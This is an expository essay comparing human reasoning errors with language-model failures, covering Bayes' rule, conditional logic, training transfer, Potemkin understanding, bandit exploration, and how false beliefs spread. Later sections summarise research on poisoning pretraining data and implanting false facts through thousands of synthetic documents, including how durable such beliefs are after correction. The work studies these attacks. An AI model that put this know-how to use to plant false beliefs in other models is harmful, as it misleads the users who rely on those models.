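The evidence on declining to answer suggests that ability and disposition are separate in language models. Reasoning training improved ability but made models less disposed to decline, larger models were not much better at declining, and some models failed to act on internal information that a problem had no solution. Among the students Klaczynski studied, ability and dispositions correlated only .19, so the two are not closely tied in people either.

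The main reason to treat open-mindedness as a trait in people is that it predicts performance on a wide range of reasoning problems. It is less clear that a model has such a general disposition. None of these studies tested whether models that decline more factual questions are also better at resisting framing or at considering the second possibility in a logic problem. Gemma revised its answers too little or too much depending on whether it could see its first answer, which was only a single letter. The models' habits may be separate products of training that happen to resemble parts of one human trait.

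A model's tendency to guess when it could decline is a cause of overconfident answers that it shares with people. Psychologists identify human thinking dispositions by their influence on when and how people use their abilities, and this tendency has the same influence in a model. Post-training can change such habits, but human dispositions are also partly open to training. The 'origins' differ in that people bring their temperament to every exam and also suffer the consequences of bluffing elsewhere, whereas a model's habits depend much more on what its developers chose to reward.

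That difference affects the remedy. Developers could reward a model for declining, but it might then learn only to say "I don't know" more often, regardless of the penalty for a mistake. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the Nature version of their argument, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues again blame accuracy scores for rewarding guesses. They now propose "open rubric" tests, which state the penalty for a mistake and measure whether the model adjusts. A model that is 60 percent sure should answer when the stated confidence threshold is 50 percent and decline when it is 75 percent. If it declines both times, it has learned caution but is not using its confidence to decide.

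## Rules people never learned and rules models fail to apply

Looking for a mistake only helps a person who has something to check the answer against. Someone who never learned how to combine a test result with the rarity of a disease can reread a medical problem many times without noticing that their answer is badly wrong. This kind of missing knowledge, called a mindware gap, is unlikely in a language model trained on textbooks, but models can still fail to apply rules they can state.

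### From a missing rule to an automatic one

Perkins modeled the word "mindware" on "software" in the 1990s, and Stanovich adopted it for the learned rules that rational thought requires. In Big Questions Online, Stanovich lists areas where people often have gaps, including probability, causal reasoning, logic, financial literacy and scientific thinking.

People can know a rule to different degrees. Some never learned it. Others learned it but need some effort to recall it, as many adults do with the formula for compound interest. Still others have practiced it so much that the correct answer comes to mind automatically. Cognitive miserliness can explain errors only in the second group, because only those people know the rule and need effort to use it.

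### A medical test worked with Bayes' rule

Stanovich's example has the same numbers as the breathalyzer problem in the Atlanta study. A virus infects 1 in 1,000 people, and a test detects every case but also comes back positive for 5 percent of people without the virus. When asked how likely it is that a randomly chosen person who tests positive has the virus, people most often say 95 percent, but the correct answer is again about 2 percent.

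Bayes' rule gives the correct answer. It follows from the fact that there are two ways to calculate the probability that a person both has the virus and tests positive:

P(virus and positive) = P(virus) × P(positive | virus)

P(virus and positive) = P(positive) × P(virus | positive)

The vertical bar means "given", so P(positive | virus) is the probability of a positive result for someone who has the virus. Setting the two right-hand sides equal and dividing by P(positive) gives the rule:

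P(virus | positive) = P(virus) × P(positive | virus) / P(positive)

A positive result can come from an infected person or from a false alarm, so its total probability is the sum of both:

P(positive) = 0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.05 = 0.05095

P(virus | positive) = 0.001 × 1 / 0.05095 ≈ 0.02

The answer of 95 percent probably comes from subtracting the false-positive rate from 100. But that gives the probability that a healthy person tests negative, which differs from the probability that someone who tests positive has the virus. The table shows how the correct answer for the same test changes with how common the virus is.

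| People who have the virus | Probability of infection after a positive test |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% |
| 1 in 100 | 17% |
| 1 in 10 | 69% |
| 1 in 2 | 95% |

People who answer 95 percent are therefore reasoning as if half the population had the virus. A positive test does still raise the probability of infection, from 0.1 percent to about 2 percent. If false alarms occurred independently, a second positive result would raise it to about 29 percent.

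### Why intelligence does not supply the rule

The arithmetic is easy, but a person has to know which numbers to combine. People gambled for thousands of years before mathematicians developed a theory of probability in the seventeenth century, and Thomas Bayes's essay appeared only in 1763. Even a very intelligent person is unlikely to rediscover the rule during a short test. Stanovich notes that medical personnel make the same error as laypeople.

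Research on "if" statements provides clearer evidence. Suppose the rule for a set of cards is that if a card has a T on it, then it also has a 7. People can draw four conclusions from this rule, but only two are valid. *Advanced Mathematical Study and the Development of Conditional Reasoning Skills* (Attridge and Inglis, 2013) reports roughly how many people draw each one.

| What the person learns about a card | Conclusion | Valid? | People who draw it |
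|---|---|---|---|
| It has a T | It has a 7 | Yes | 100% |
| It has no T | It has no 7 | No | 55% |
| It has a 7 | It has a T | No | 75% |
| It has no 7 | It has no T | Yes | 60% |

Two valid conclusions follow from the rule "if a card has a T, it has a 7": a card with a T has a 7, and a card without a 7 has no T. Several studies have found that more intelligent people draw the second conclusion less often. If intelligence supplied the rules of logic, they would draw both more often. Jonathan Evans and colleagues explain that more intelligent people tend to think the rule is relevant only to cards with a T, so a card without a 7 seems to fall outside it. To reach the valid conclusion, they would have to suppose that the card has a T, infer that it must also have a 7, and notice the contradiction.

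Attridge and Inglis also describe an earlier study in which Inglis and Adrian Simpson found that first-year mathematics students came closer to the logician's answers than other students of equal intelligence. Something besides intelligence must explain the difference, but it could be training, thinking dispositions, or the kind of person who chooses mathematics.

### What training changes in people

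Geoffrey Fong, David Krantz and Richard Nisbett published the best-known study of statistical training in 1986. They taught people the law of large numbers, which says that a large sample is a better guide than a small one. Some people received an explanation of the rule, some studied worked examples, and some did both. All three groups then reasoned statistically about everyday problems more often than untrained people did, and they also did so on kinds of problems their examples had not covered.

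The researchers also tested whether a university statistics course had this effect outside the classroom. They telephoned students for what seemed to be an unrelated survey about sport and asked why the best new baseball player of the year usually does less well the following season. Part of the answer is chance, because an exceptional season is partly luck and the luck seldom repeats. Students at the end of the course were more likely to mention chance than those at the start.

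Training in logic has been less successful. In another 1986 study, Patricia Cheng and colleagues gave people 40 hours of instruction on "if" statements, including all four conclusions in the table. Afterward, they did not do significantly better on four versions of Wason's card problem, even though they had presumably learned to state the rules.

Attridge and Inglis followed students in England, aged about 16 at the start, through their first year of advanced school subjects. They analyzed results from 44 who took mathematics and 38 who took English literature but not mathematics. The students judged 32 abstract problems of the four types at the beginning and end of the year. The mathematics course did not teach the logic of "if", and only one of 929 recent examination questions contained an explicit "if ... then" sentence.

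The mathematics students improved on three of the four types. They accepted the first valid conclusion more often, by about 0.4 standard deviations, and the two invalid ones less often, by about 0.6 and 0.5. But they also accepted the second valid conclusion less often, by about 0.4. The literature students did not change significantly on any type. The mathematics students became more logical on balance, but mostly by coming to think that the rule doesn't apply to cards without a T.

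Attridge and Inglis suggest that school mathematics teaches this reading because students spend so much time working forward from assumptions. A student solving an equation assumes it is true and works out what follows. Students do not usually reason backward from a false consequence until a later course introduces proof by contradiction. This could also explain why such training would not help with Wason's cards, since a person who thinks the rule concerns only cards with an A would turn over the A and leave the 7.

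The students chose their own subjects, and the mathematics group began the year with higher scores on tests of fluid intelligence and cognitive reflection. The difference between the groups remained after the researchers controlled for those scores and for earlier grades, but students who choose mathematics may be the ones most likely to benefit from it. The mathematics students gained no more than the literature students on either test, so the course did not seem to improve thinking in general.

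Training can therefore transfer to new topics, as it did in Fong's study, but it does not reliably transfer to problems that require using the rule differently. People may also need to practise recognizing where a rule applies. In Big Questions Online, Stanovich says that people can learn to think in probabilities, but less easily than they learn a simple habit such as considering every possibility.

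### Defining a concept and using it

*Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* suggests that models might also benefit from "targeted formal education". Models can already state almost any textbook rule, which is one thing education provides. A person who can explain a rule clearly can usually apply it too, at least in simple cases. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that it is unsafe to infer the same about models.

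Mancoridis and colleagues argue that examinations work for people because people misunderstand a concept in only a few of the many conceivable ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, for example, will get every haiku wrong in the same way. A teacher can therefore choose a small set of questions, called a keystone, that only a person who understands the concept would answer correctly. If a model can misunderstand a concept in ways that no person would, it might answer the keystone questions correctly and still fail elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend.

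"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. Each model defined a concept, then judged whether examples fit it, wrote its own examples, and edited examples so that they did or did not fit. Economics students wrote examples for the game theory questions, and behavioral scientists labeled posts from an online forum for the questions about bias.

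The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 percent of the time. The table shows how often they failed to use a concept they had defined correctly. For judging examples, the paper doubles the error rate so that guessing scores 1, but the table gives the undoubled rate.

| Model | Errors in judging examples | Errors in writing examples | Errors in editing examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 23% | 29% |
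| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| All seven models | 28% | 40% | 40% |

In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then filled a gap in a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and acknowledged this when asked. To look for this kind of inconsistency more widely, the researchers asked models to write an example or a non-example of a concept, then judge it in a separate conversation. GPT-4o disagreed with itself in 32 percent of cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in about 30 percent.

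The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 gave answers that contradicted each other in only 2 percent of cases, yet it did not use the concepts much better than the other models. Its errors look more like a consistent misreading of the concepts than a failure to apply its own understanding. Some may also reflect disagreement with the human labels, because it is often debatable whether a forum post shows a particular bias.

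The study's main weakness is its assumption that people who can define a concept can also use it. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that they think no informed person would make, but they do not report human scores on these tasks. The people in Cheng's study still could not solve the card problems after 40 hours of instruction in logic, so people too can know a rule without being able to use it. Mancoridis and colleagues partly address this by also requiring a model to judge some examples correctly to pass the keystone. Models that met this stricter requirement did only modestly better on later questions.

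### Working out the right action and taking another

A model that fails to apply a rule may not know how to carry it out. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) could rule this out for many errors because their model wrote out its calculation before each choice. They used a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a player has 50 presses to earn as much as possible from several buttons, each with a different average reward. Pressing the best button so far earns a reliable reward, but a button the player has hardly tried might be better.

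A well-known solution is the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm, which gives each button its average reward plus a bonus for uncertainty. In the standard version, the score of a button is

average reward + √(2 × ln(total presses) / presses of this button)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose that after 10 presses, a player has pressed green 8 times for an average reward of 0.50 and blue twice for an average of 0.30:

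green = 0.50 + √(2 × 2.30 / 8) = 1.26

blue = 0.30 + √(2 × 2.30 / 2) = 1.82

The algorithm presses blue, even though green has paid more on average, because two presses are weak evidence about blue. If there were also a red button that the player had never pressed, the algorithm would press it first.

Schmied and colleagues asked Gemma 2 27B, a 2024 model, to write out this algorithm, calculate the scores and act on them. They ran 64 games of 50 presses. The model identified the button with the highest score in 87 percent of its written calculations. But after a correct calculation it pressed that button only 21 percent of the time. In 58 percent of cases it pressed the best-scoring button among those it had already tried, which the researchers call a greedy action. (The paper's introduction gives this figure as 64 percent.)

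Greedy play is sometimes reasonable. With 20 buttons and only 50 presses, trying every button uses up much of the game, and the larger Gemma models lost less reward than the UCB algorithm did. But the researchers had told the model to follow its calculation, so its greedy choices were failures to follow the rule even when they happened to work well. A mindware gap can't explain these failures, since the model wrote out the rule and usually worked out the right answer.

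Gemma 2 27B improved almost to the algorithm's level when it had to try every button at the start. It could choose sensibly among buttons once it had seen their rewards, so its main difficulty was choosing an untried one.

Training also helped. The researchers had two smaller versions, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, practice the game, and made the reasoning and choices that succeeded more probable. Both then earned more, and the smaller one explored 12 percent more of the buttons. Adding a reward for pressing untried buttons increased exploration further. When the researchers trained the smaller model on examples of the algorithm's play, it did about as well as the algorithm. The researchers conclude that training narrows the gap between knowing and doing, but their main results cover exploration and rewards, and don't include another comparison of the models' calculations with their actions.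 Schmied and colleagues call for tests of larger models, since all of theirs were small or medium-sized.

### Teaching a model to update its beliefs

Bayes' rule applies whenever evidence arrives in stages, including when learning what another person wants. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested whether models acting as flight-booking assistants could do this. In each of five rounds, the model saw three flights that differed in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, recommended one to a simulated user, and then learned which flight the user had chosen. The users' preferences stayed the same throughout, so a good assistant should improve with each round.

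A simplified case shows how the updating works. Suppose the user cares about only one thing, which is a low price, few stops or a short flight, each with a probability of one third. In the first round, the user chooses the cheapest flight, which also has the fewest stops but is not the shortest. This rules out a short flight and raises the probability of each of the other two to one half. In the next round, the user chooses the flight with the fewest stops, although it is not the cheapest, so the user must care about stops.

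In the real task, a user could have a strong or weak preference in either direction, or no preference, for each of the four features. That gives 5⁴ = 625 combinations, or 624 possible users after excluding the one with no preferences at all. The researchers wrote a program, the Bayesian assistant, that applied Bayes' rule to all 624 and used the result to choose a flight. It chose the best flight 58 percent of the time after one round and 81 percent after five, compared with 33 percent for guessing.

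Most of the eight models tested learned little after the first round. Gemma 2 9B (2024) was right 37 percent of the time after both one round and five, and GPT-4.1 Mini (2025) went from 40 to 42 percent. The best, Llama 3 70B (2024), went from 45 to 58 percent. People in the same role improved from 39 to 47 percent, so they also fell far short of the Bayesian assistant. Neither asking the models to reason step by step nor giving them 30 rounds helped much. Two of the researchers, van Steenkiste and Linzen, explain in *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (2026) that untrained models often make a simple assumption, such as that everyone wants the cheapest option.

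The researchers then trained three of the models on example conversations. One version of each model learned from an assistant that always recommended the flight the user wanted, and the other from the Bayesian assistant, which was often wrong in the early rounds. The table shows accuracy after five rounds.

| Model | Before training | Trained on correct answers | Trained on the Bayesian assistant's guesses |
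|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

The models sometimes learned more from the Bayesian assistant's mistaken guesses than from correct answers. In the first round, nothing in the conversation shows what the user wants, so a model trained on the correct answer has no evidence from which to derive it. The Bayesian assistant's guesses always follow from the evidence so far, so they provide examples of how to use that evidence.

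The training also transferred to other tasks. Gemma 2 9B was trained only on flights, but its accuracy rose from 37 to 66 percent on hotels and from 54 to 73 percent on an online shopping task with real products. Models trained directly on the shopping task did better still. All these tasks involve inferring a user's preferences from choices, so the results do not show that the models would also improve on medical tests. Qiu and colleagues leave open whether the method would help larger models or models trained to reason.

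In another test, similar to the button experiment, they asked the models to rate the user's preferences directly, such as how much the user cared about price on a scale of 1 to 5. A separate program then chose flights based on those ratings. Its choices were generally more accurate than the models' own recommendations, so the ratings contained information about the user that the recommendations did not fully reflect.

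Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, trained simple programs, called probes, to read the probabilities of different user preferences from the internal activity of the same trained models. In Gemma 2 9B, the probes found these probabilities in the middle layers after either kind of training, but they were closer to the correct values in the version that had learned from the Bayesian assistant. Two of the researchers had worked on the original study, so this is not an independent check.

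That version also used this information nearly as well as Bayes' rule would allow. The version trained on correct answers had less accurate information and did not use all of it. When the researchers transferred the better version's internal beliefs into it, its recommendations improved but were still not as good as the better version's. The remaining difference must come from how it turns beliefs into choices, so training on correct answers had left weaknesses both in what the model inferred about the user and in how it acted on those inferences.

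### Probability judgments in GPT-5

Most of the models in these experiments are from 2024, and newer models may follow the rules of probability more reliably. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) compared GPT-5, a reasoning model released in August 2025, with 553 Americans who had taken part in a study before the 2020 presidential election. Each person had estimated 78 probabilities, such as the chance that Joe Biden would win Ohio, or would win both Ohio and Missouri. The researchers gave GPT-5 the same questions 553 times, each time with the age, sex, education and home state of one participant. They told it to answer intuitively and to ignore what it knew about the election result.

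Winning two states can't be more likely than winning either one of them. People broke this rule in 58.5 percent of judgments about two events both happening, and GPT-5 in 18.8 percent. People rated the combination as more likely than each of its parts in over a third of these errors, and GPT-5 almost never did. In judgments about whether at least one of two events would happen, people were wrong 57.5 percent of the time and GPT-5 18.7 percent.

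The difference was even larger for probabilities that should add up to 100 percent. With two candidates and two states, there are four possible results. The total of people's estimates for the four was off by an average of 125 percentage points, compared with about a tenth of a point for GPT-5. This may be partly because GPT-5 had access to its seven most recent answers and could adjust the next one to fit, whereas people had to remember theirs.

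These results concern whether the estimates agree with one another, which is a weaker requirement than accuracy. An assistant that gave Biden a 90 percent chance of winning Montana and Trump 10 percent would be consistent but badly wrong. The study also did not ask GPT-5 to revise an estimate after new evidence, so it does not show whether the model would do better than the older ones at recommending flights. Still, in almost a fifth of the relevant judgments, GPT-5 broke a rule that it can surely state, though most of the violations were small.

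### Is this a mindware gap?

A model can fail to apply a rule in at least three ways. It may not recognize that the rule is relevant, it may carry out the rule incorrectly, or it may reach the right result and then act differently. Naming the rule should fix only the first kind of error. The questions in Mancoridis's tests included the name of the concept, and the prompt in the button game included a request for the algorithm, so failure to recognize the rule can't explain those errors. It might explain some of the errors with flights, where nothing in the conversation mentioned probability. Asking the model to reason step by step did not help there, but telling it to use Bayes' rule would be a more direct test.

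Incorrect execution explains the 13 percent of Gemma's calculations that picked the wrong button, and probably many of the errors with concepts. The only remaining explanation for most of Gemma's greedy choices is that it did not act on the result of its calculation. The closest human equivalent is failed override, as when Stephen Jay Gould knew the right answer to the Linda problem but still felt drawn to the wrong one. A habit of repeating rewarded choices may compete with the rule in Gemma much as a strong intuition does in people, though the experiment did not establish where that habit came from.

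None of these failures is a mindware gap in the original sense. People who answer 95 percent to the virus problem have often never learned Bayes' rule, whereas a model that fails to update its beliefs can usually write the rule out. The errors can look the same, but never having learned the rule, the main cause in people, does not explain a model's errors with common textbook rules. It could still explain errors with rules that appear rarely or never in the training text, such as a company's internal procedures.

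Models seem to have a similar problem to people who have learned a rule but not practised it. Cheng's participants still failed the card problems after 40 hours of instruction in logic, and Gemma wrote out an algorithm but did not follow it. Worked examples helped Fong's participants apply the law of large numbers to new problems, and they helped Qiu's models use what they had learned about flights in tasks about hotels and shopping. A model that can already state a rule is therefore likely to benefit more from practice in using it than from another explanation.

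## False beliefs that resist correction, in people and in training text

Teaching can supply a missing rule, but it helps less when an error comes from contaminated mindware, which the person has already learned. According to *A Taxonomy of Bias*, a blog post that summarizes Stanovich's 2009 book, he defines contaminated mindware as mindware that leads to harmful actions and resists critical evaluation.

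One of Stanovich's examples comes from the 1980s, when some psychotherapists thought they had found a way to uncover repressed memories of childhood sexual abuse. They assumed that if a patient believed the abuse had happened, it had, and they did not look for independent evidence. The idea spread through their professional associations, and courts convicted several people of abuse. Stanovich notes that such beliefs are often fairly complicated and may attract intelligent people at least as much as others.

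### Why false beliefs spread

Stanovich takes his explanation from memetics, which treats ideas as replicators, like genes. A gene can spread without benefiting the animal that carries it, and an idea can spread without being true or useful to the person who holds it. He lists four reasons why mindware spreads:

- It helps the people who hold it.
- It fits dispositions that people already have.
- It leads people to have more children, who then learn it from their parents.
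- It has properties that make people pass it on, whatever it does for them.

A chain letter spreads only because people pass it on. Suppose a letter tells its readers to send it to five other people or suffer misfortune, and a proportion *q* of readers obey:

new senders per sender = 5q

The letter keeps spreading if 5q > 1, so q > 0.20

If a quarter of readers obey, each sender produces 1.25 new senders, and after ten rounds there are about nine times as many senders as at the start. The threat doesn't have to be true for this to happen, as long as it frightens enough readers.

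Some beliefs also discourage their holders from checking them. A belief may be impossible to test, include the idea that doubt is wrong, or turn people against its critics. It can also make testing seem too dangerous. Some groups that practice female genital mutilation believe that a baby will die if its head touches the clitoris during birth, so anyone who believes this has a strong reason not to test it.

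Memetics can easily become circular when the only evidence that an idea is good at spreading is that it has spread. Stanovich partly avoids this by naming properties, such as being untestable, that researchers could identify without knowing how popular a belief is. His examples illustrate the idea, but a proper test would compare how far beliefs with and without these properties spread.

### Why lessons in logic help little

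In Beautiful Minds, Stanovich says that people with contaminated mindware have too much mindware, not too little. He agrees with the psychologist Steven Pinker that a tutorial in logic or probability is unlikely to change the minds of believers in the QAnon conspiracy theory. Logic shows what follows from a set of assumptions, so it doesn't protect someone whose assumptions are false. The therapists' conclusion that abuse had occurred followed from their rule about patients' beliefs, but the rule was wrong.

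Stanovich recommends that people treat their beliefs as hypotheses, especially those they learned in childhood before they could evaluate them. But he doubts that individuals can do much alone. He puts more trust in institutions such as science, where researchers with different biases check one another's work, though he worries that this checking fails when they share the same bias.

Stanovich has also changed his mind about conspiracy beliefs. When he and his colleagues built the CART, they counted these beliefs as contaminated mindware and assumed that it was best to hold none. He and Toplak now think this was a mistake, because conspiracies do occur and large organizations often have reasons to hide what they are doing. A conspiracy, minimally defined, is two or more people secretly working together toward a goal that matters to the public. Some suspicion of hidden forces is therefore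 reasonable, although people can take it too far. Stanovich adds that psychologists have tended to study the most outlandish conspiracy beliefs and then apply their findings to unsettled claims.

This change also affects how to recognize contaminated mindware. Resistance to correction is a fault only when the evidence is against the belief, because a well-supported belief should survive weak arguments against it.

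### Intelligence and unfounded beliefs

If intelligent people are as likely as others to acquire contaminated mindware, intelligence should not predict who holds unfounded beliefs. Erceg, Galić and Bubić (2019) tested this in *"Dysrationalia" Among University Students*, with 159 humanities and social science students in Croatia, 129 of them women. The students rated 13 statements about superstition, luck, the paranormal and extrasensory perception, such as "Dreams can provide information about the future." They also took a 36-item intelligence test and three sets of reasoning problems, including the Cognitive Reflection Test, and answered questionnaires about thinking style and self-control.

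| Measure | Correlation with unfounded beliefs | Share of differences in belief explained |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | −.04 | 0% |
| Reasoning problems | −.18 | 3% |
| Need for cognition | −.23 | 4% |
| Trust in one's own intuition | .35 | 11% |
| Self-control | −.16 | 2% |

Trust in intuition was the best predictor, but the five measures together explained only about a fifth of the differences. The reasoning problems contributed little, which fits Stanovich's view that better reasoning would help only a little.

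The correlation of −.04 with intelligence doesn't rule out a link, because with 159 people the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −.19 to .12. The students also scored high on the intelligence test and held few unfounded beliefs, with an average rating of 1.9 out of 5, so the narrow range of beliefs may have hidden a link. Erceg and colleagues accept that intelligence might predict such beliefs in a more representative sample.

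They also cite a 2016 conference paper by Čavojová that did find a role for intelligence in combination with thinking dispositions. They tested for a similar combined effect in their own data and found none, but their sample was small for that test. The evidence therefore rules out a strong link with intelligence among students like these, but not a modest link in the general population. The Mensa survey doesn't settle the question either, because Mensa members may differ from other intelligent people.

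### From a web page to an answer

A false claim on the web has to pass through several stages before it affects a language model's answers, starting with developers' filtering of the text they collect. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, point out that these filters target obvious problems such as spam and abuse and are not designed to catch plausible false statements. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, conclude that public discussion pages are also a feasible way for people to deliberately get harmful text into pretraining data.

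The next influence is how often a claim appears. People tend to find a statement more believable after hearing it repeatedly, even when they know the right answer. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. Churina and colleagues tested for a similar effect in four Qwen2.5 models from 2024, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They trained the models further on statements about 52 well-known facts and varied the share of statements that gave a false alternative, such as the claim that the tiger is the fastest animal.

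When 10 percent of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer 5 to 9 percent of the time. At 50 percent, they gave it 27 to 33 percent of the time, and at 90 percent or more, over 55 percent. The share of unclear answers hardly changed, so the models mostly switched from correct answers to false ones rather than becoming less certain. Their exposure to false statements was very heavy, because the training text contained only statements about the chosen facts. The experiment is therefore most relevant to subjects on which false statements are nearly as common as true ones, or more common.

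When sources conflict, one might hope that training favors the truth because true statements agree with one another. Testing this is harder than it seems. Suppose a model has learned that half of its sources give the right answer and the rest are divided equally among ten wrong ones. If it simply reproduces those frequencies, it gives the right answer a probability of .50 and each wrong answer .05. It then prefers the truth to any single error by ten to one, although it has no tendency toward truth at all. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, avoids this by adding up all the possible errors:

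share for the truth = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(each possible error))

Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in this training text would assign the correct solution 50 percent of the probability. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters assigned it 59 percent, but smaller models showed no preference for it. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, models of every size assigned the correct solution only 44 to 49 percent, and the shortfall from 50 percent came from differences in the length of the solutions.

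Popular myths resemble the consistent rule more than the random errors, because many people make the same mistake, so these results suggest that training does not automatically discount them. However, the models were tiny and most of the data was mathematical. The models also favored the truth over one other false rule, so consistency can't be the only thing that matters.

They do fit an early finding about larger models. TruthfulQA, a test that Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published in 2022, showed that models of the time reproduced falsehoods common among people. The test is weak evidence about newer models, because its questions and answers have been public for years and a model could have learned them in training.

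Post-training doesn't necessarily remove what a model has learned from false documents. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which some effects survived both instruction tuning and training on human preferences. It also cites Chen and colleagues (2026), who found that models failed to correct false claims during routine tasks, even though they corrected the same claims in isolation. For example, a model might reject a health myth when asked about it directly but repeat it when asked to write a leaflet based on it.

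### Implanting false facts

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested how deeply models absorb false claims they are trained on. The experiments covered 24 claims and mostly used Llama 3.3 70B, a 2024 model. For each claim, another model wrote 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated the claim as true. The researchers trained a separate copy of Llama on each set, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

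They counted a claim as a belief to the extent that the model applied it to related problems, kept it when challenged, and represented it internally like a true statement. One claim was that cakes bake best at 450°F, although the usual temperature is 350°F. To test whether the model applied this claim, they asked it to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last at high temperatures.

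The model generally used the false claims in such tasks, except for the most implausible ones. It also kept most of them when the researchers warned it that it had just been trained on something false, and when Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) argued against the claims for four turns. When the researchers put a false claim in the prompt instead of training the model on it, the model often used the claim but abandoned it under pressure.

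More reasoning did not help much either. The researchers repeated the test with six of the facts in Qwen3-32B, a 2025 reasoning model, and varied the length of its reasoning up to about 1,200 tokens. It switched between the false and the true version in at most about 10 percent of cases. One response mentioned that 350°F was common advice but still settled on 450°F. Slocum and colleagues suggest that current training gives models little incentive to question facts they have learned.

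Implausible claims were less stable. After training on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law, the model used that law to solve physics problems. But when the researchers asked it to criticize a text that stated the law, it could identify the law as false. The model had learned the claim but kept the knowledge that contradicts it, and it used one or the other depending on the request.

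The researchers added a notice to every document saying that it was synthetic and intended to make models believe something false. In another version, the notice also listed which parts were false. The most surprising result was that the notices weakened belief in the most implausible claims but had little effect on the others, even though the model easily recognized the documents as false when asked about them. It made little difference whether the documents cited famous institutions, invented ones or none.

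*Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (2025) proposes a different use of labels. Fact-checked falsehoods would appear in 5 to 10 percent of the fine-tuning text, each marked as false and accompanied by the correct information. The notices in the experiment didn't supply the correct information, so their failure suggests that a label alone is not enough, but it doesn't show that this proposal would fail.

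Training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents was usually enough to instill a claim. These documents all supported that claim and came at the end of training, so ordinary misinformation scattered through pretraining may have weaker effects.

### What remains after a correction

A model's answer to a direct question is a poor predictor of how it will use a false fact. Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models on 1,000 statements per country that named a false capital, such as Berlin for France, and trained matching copies on true statements. A program then asked the models seven yes-or-no questions about a list of eight cities, such as whether the capital of France was one of four named cities, and picked the city that best fitted the answers. The table shows four of the models.

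| Model | False capital preferred in direct questions | False capital picked in the game (after true / false training) | True capital picked in the game (after true / false training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B (2024) | 100% | 7% / 21% | 57% / 34% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (2024) | 99% | 1% / 3% | 96% / 88% |
| Gemma-2-9B (2024) | 99% | 3% / 13% | 88% / 62% |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Base (2026) | 100% | 0% / 3% | 99% / 96% |

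Almost all the direct answers gave the false capitals, but the effect on the game was much smaller. Gemma's correct picks fell by 26 percentage points, more than twice the rise in its picks of the false capital, because a mixture of answers about Paris and Berlin can point to a third city.

The facts in the earlier experiment may have spread further because the training text was varied. Slocum and colleagues found that training a model on more varied documents made little difference to its answers to direct questions, but made it use a false claim much more often in related problems. Popular myths also appear in many forms on the web, so they may affect more than a model's answers to direct questions about them.

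In one experiment, Tian and Rizoiu trained the model on the false statements in place of the true ones, then corrected it by training it on the true capitals. It again preferred the true capitals in at least 96 percent of direct comparisons, but the program picked the true capital in only 10.8 percent of games, which is worse than guessing. A copy that had never seen the false statements reached 88.4 percent in the games after the same correction. The corrected model's yes-or-no answers about capitals had become almost random. It had not kept the false belief, since only 25 of 825 games ended with the false capital. The damage was much smaller when the false statements had appeared alongside true ones, as they usually would on the web.

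The researchers also tested real misinformation. In January 2020, Facebook posts claimed that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson during the Australian bushfires. Police had actually taken legal action against 183 people, and had charged only 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires. The researchers trained a Qwen3.5 model (2026) on text in which passages from such posts made up 1.76 percent of the tokens. When they asked for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires, the model mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers. It did so in 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts, and in 1 of 36 after training on neutral text.

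Only seven of the 15 false answers gave the number 183, so a check for that number would have missed the other eight. In a follow-up, passages with the phrase "arrests for arson" led the model to repeat the claim in more than half of its answers, even when the passages gave the correct figure of 24. Passages with the wrong number but the correct description of the charges never led it to repeat the claim.

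People tend to remember the gist of a story longer than its exact figures. In 1994, the psychologists Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert studied the continued influence effect, in which misinformation that people remember still affects their inferences after it has been corrected. False explanations of why something happened are especially hard to correct in people.

### Does resistance to correction carry over?

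Language models pick up false beliefs from what people write, much as people pick them up from one another, so exposure is a cause of error in both. But the beliefs spread for different reasons. A chain letter spreads among people because it frightens them, but it can reach a model without frightening it if frightened people have posted enough copies on the web.

People resist correction of beliefs that matter to them, and a belief that teaches that doubt is wrong can also keep them away from its critics. A model doesn't choose its training text, so such a belief can't keep criticism out of that text. For a well-known myth, the text usually contains the claim, its refutation and the contexts in which people write each of them. Which one the model produces then depends partly on the request, as it did with the law of gravity.

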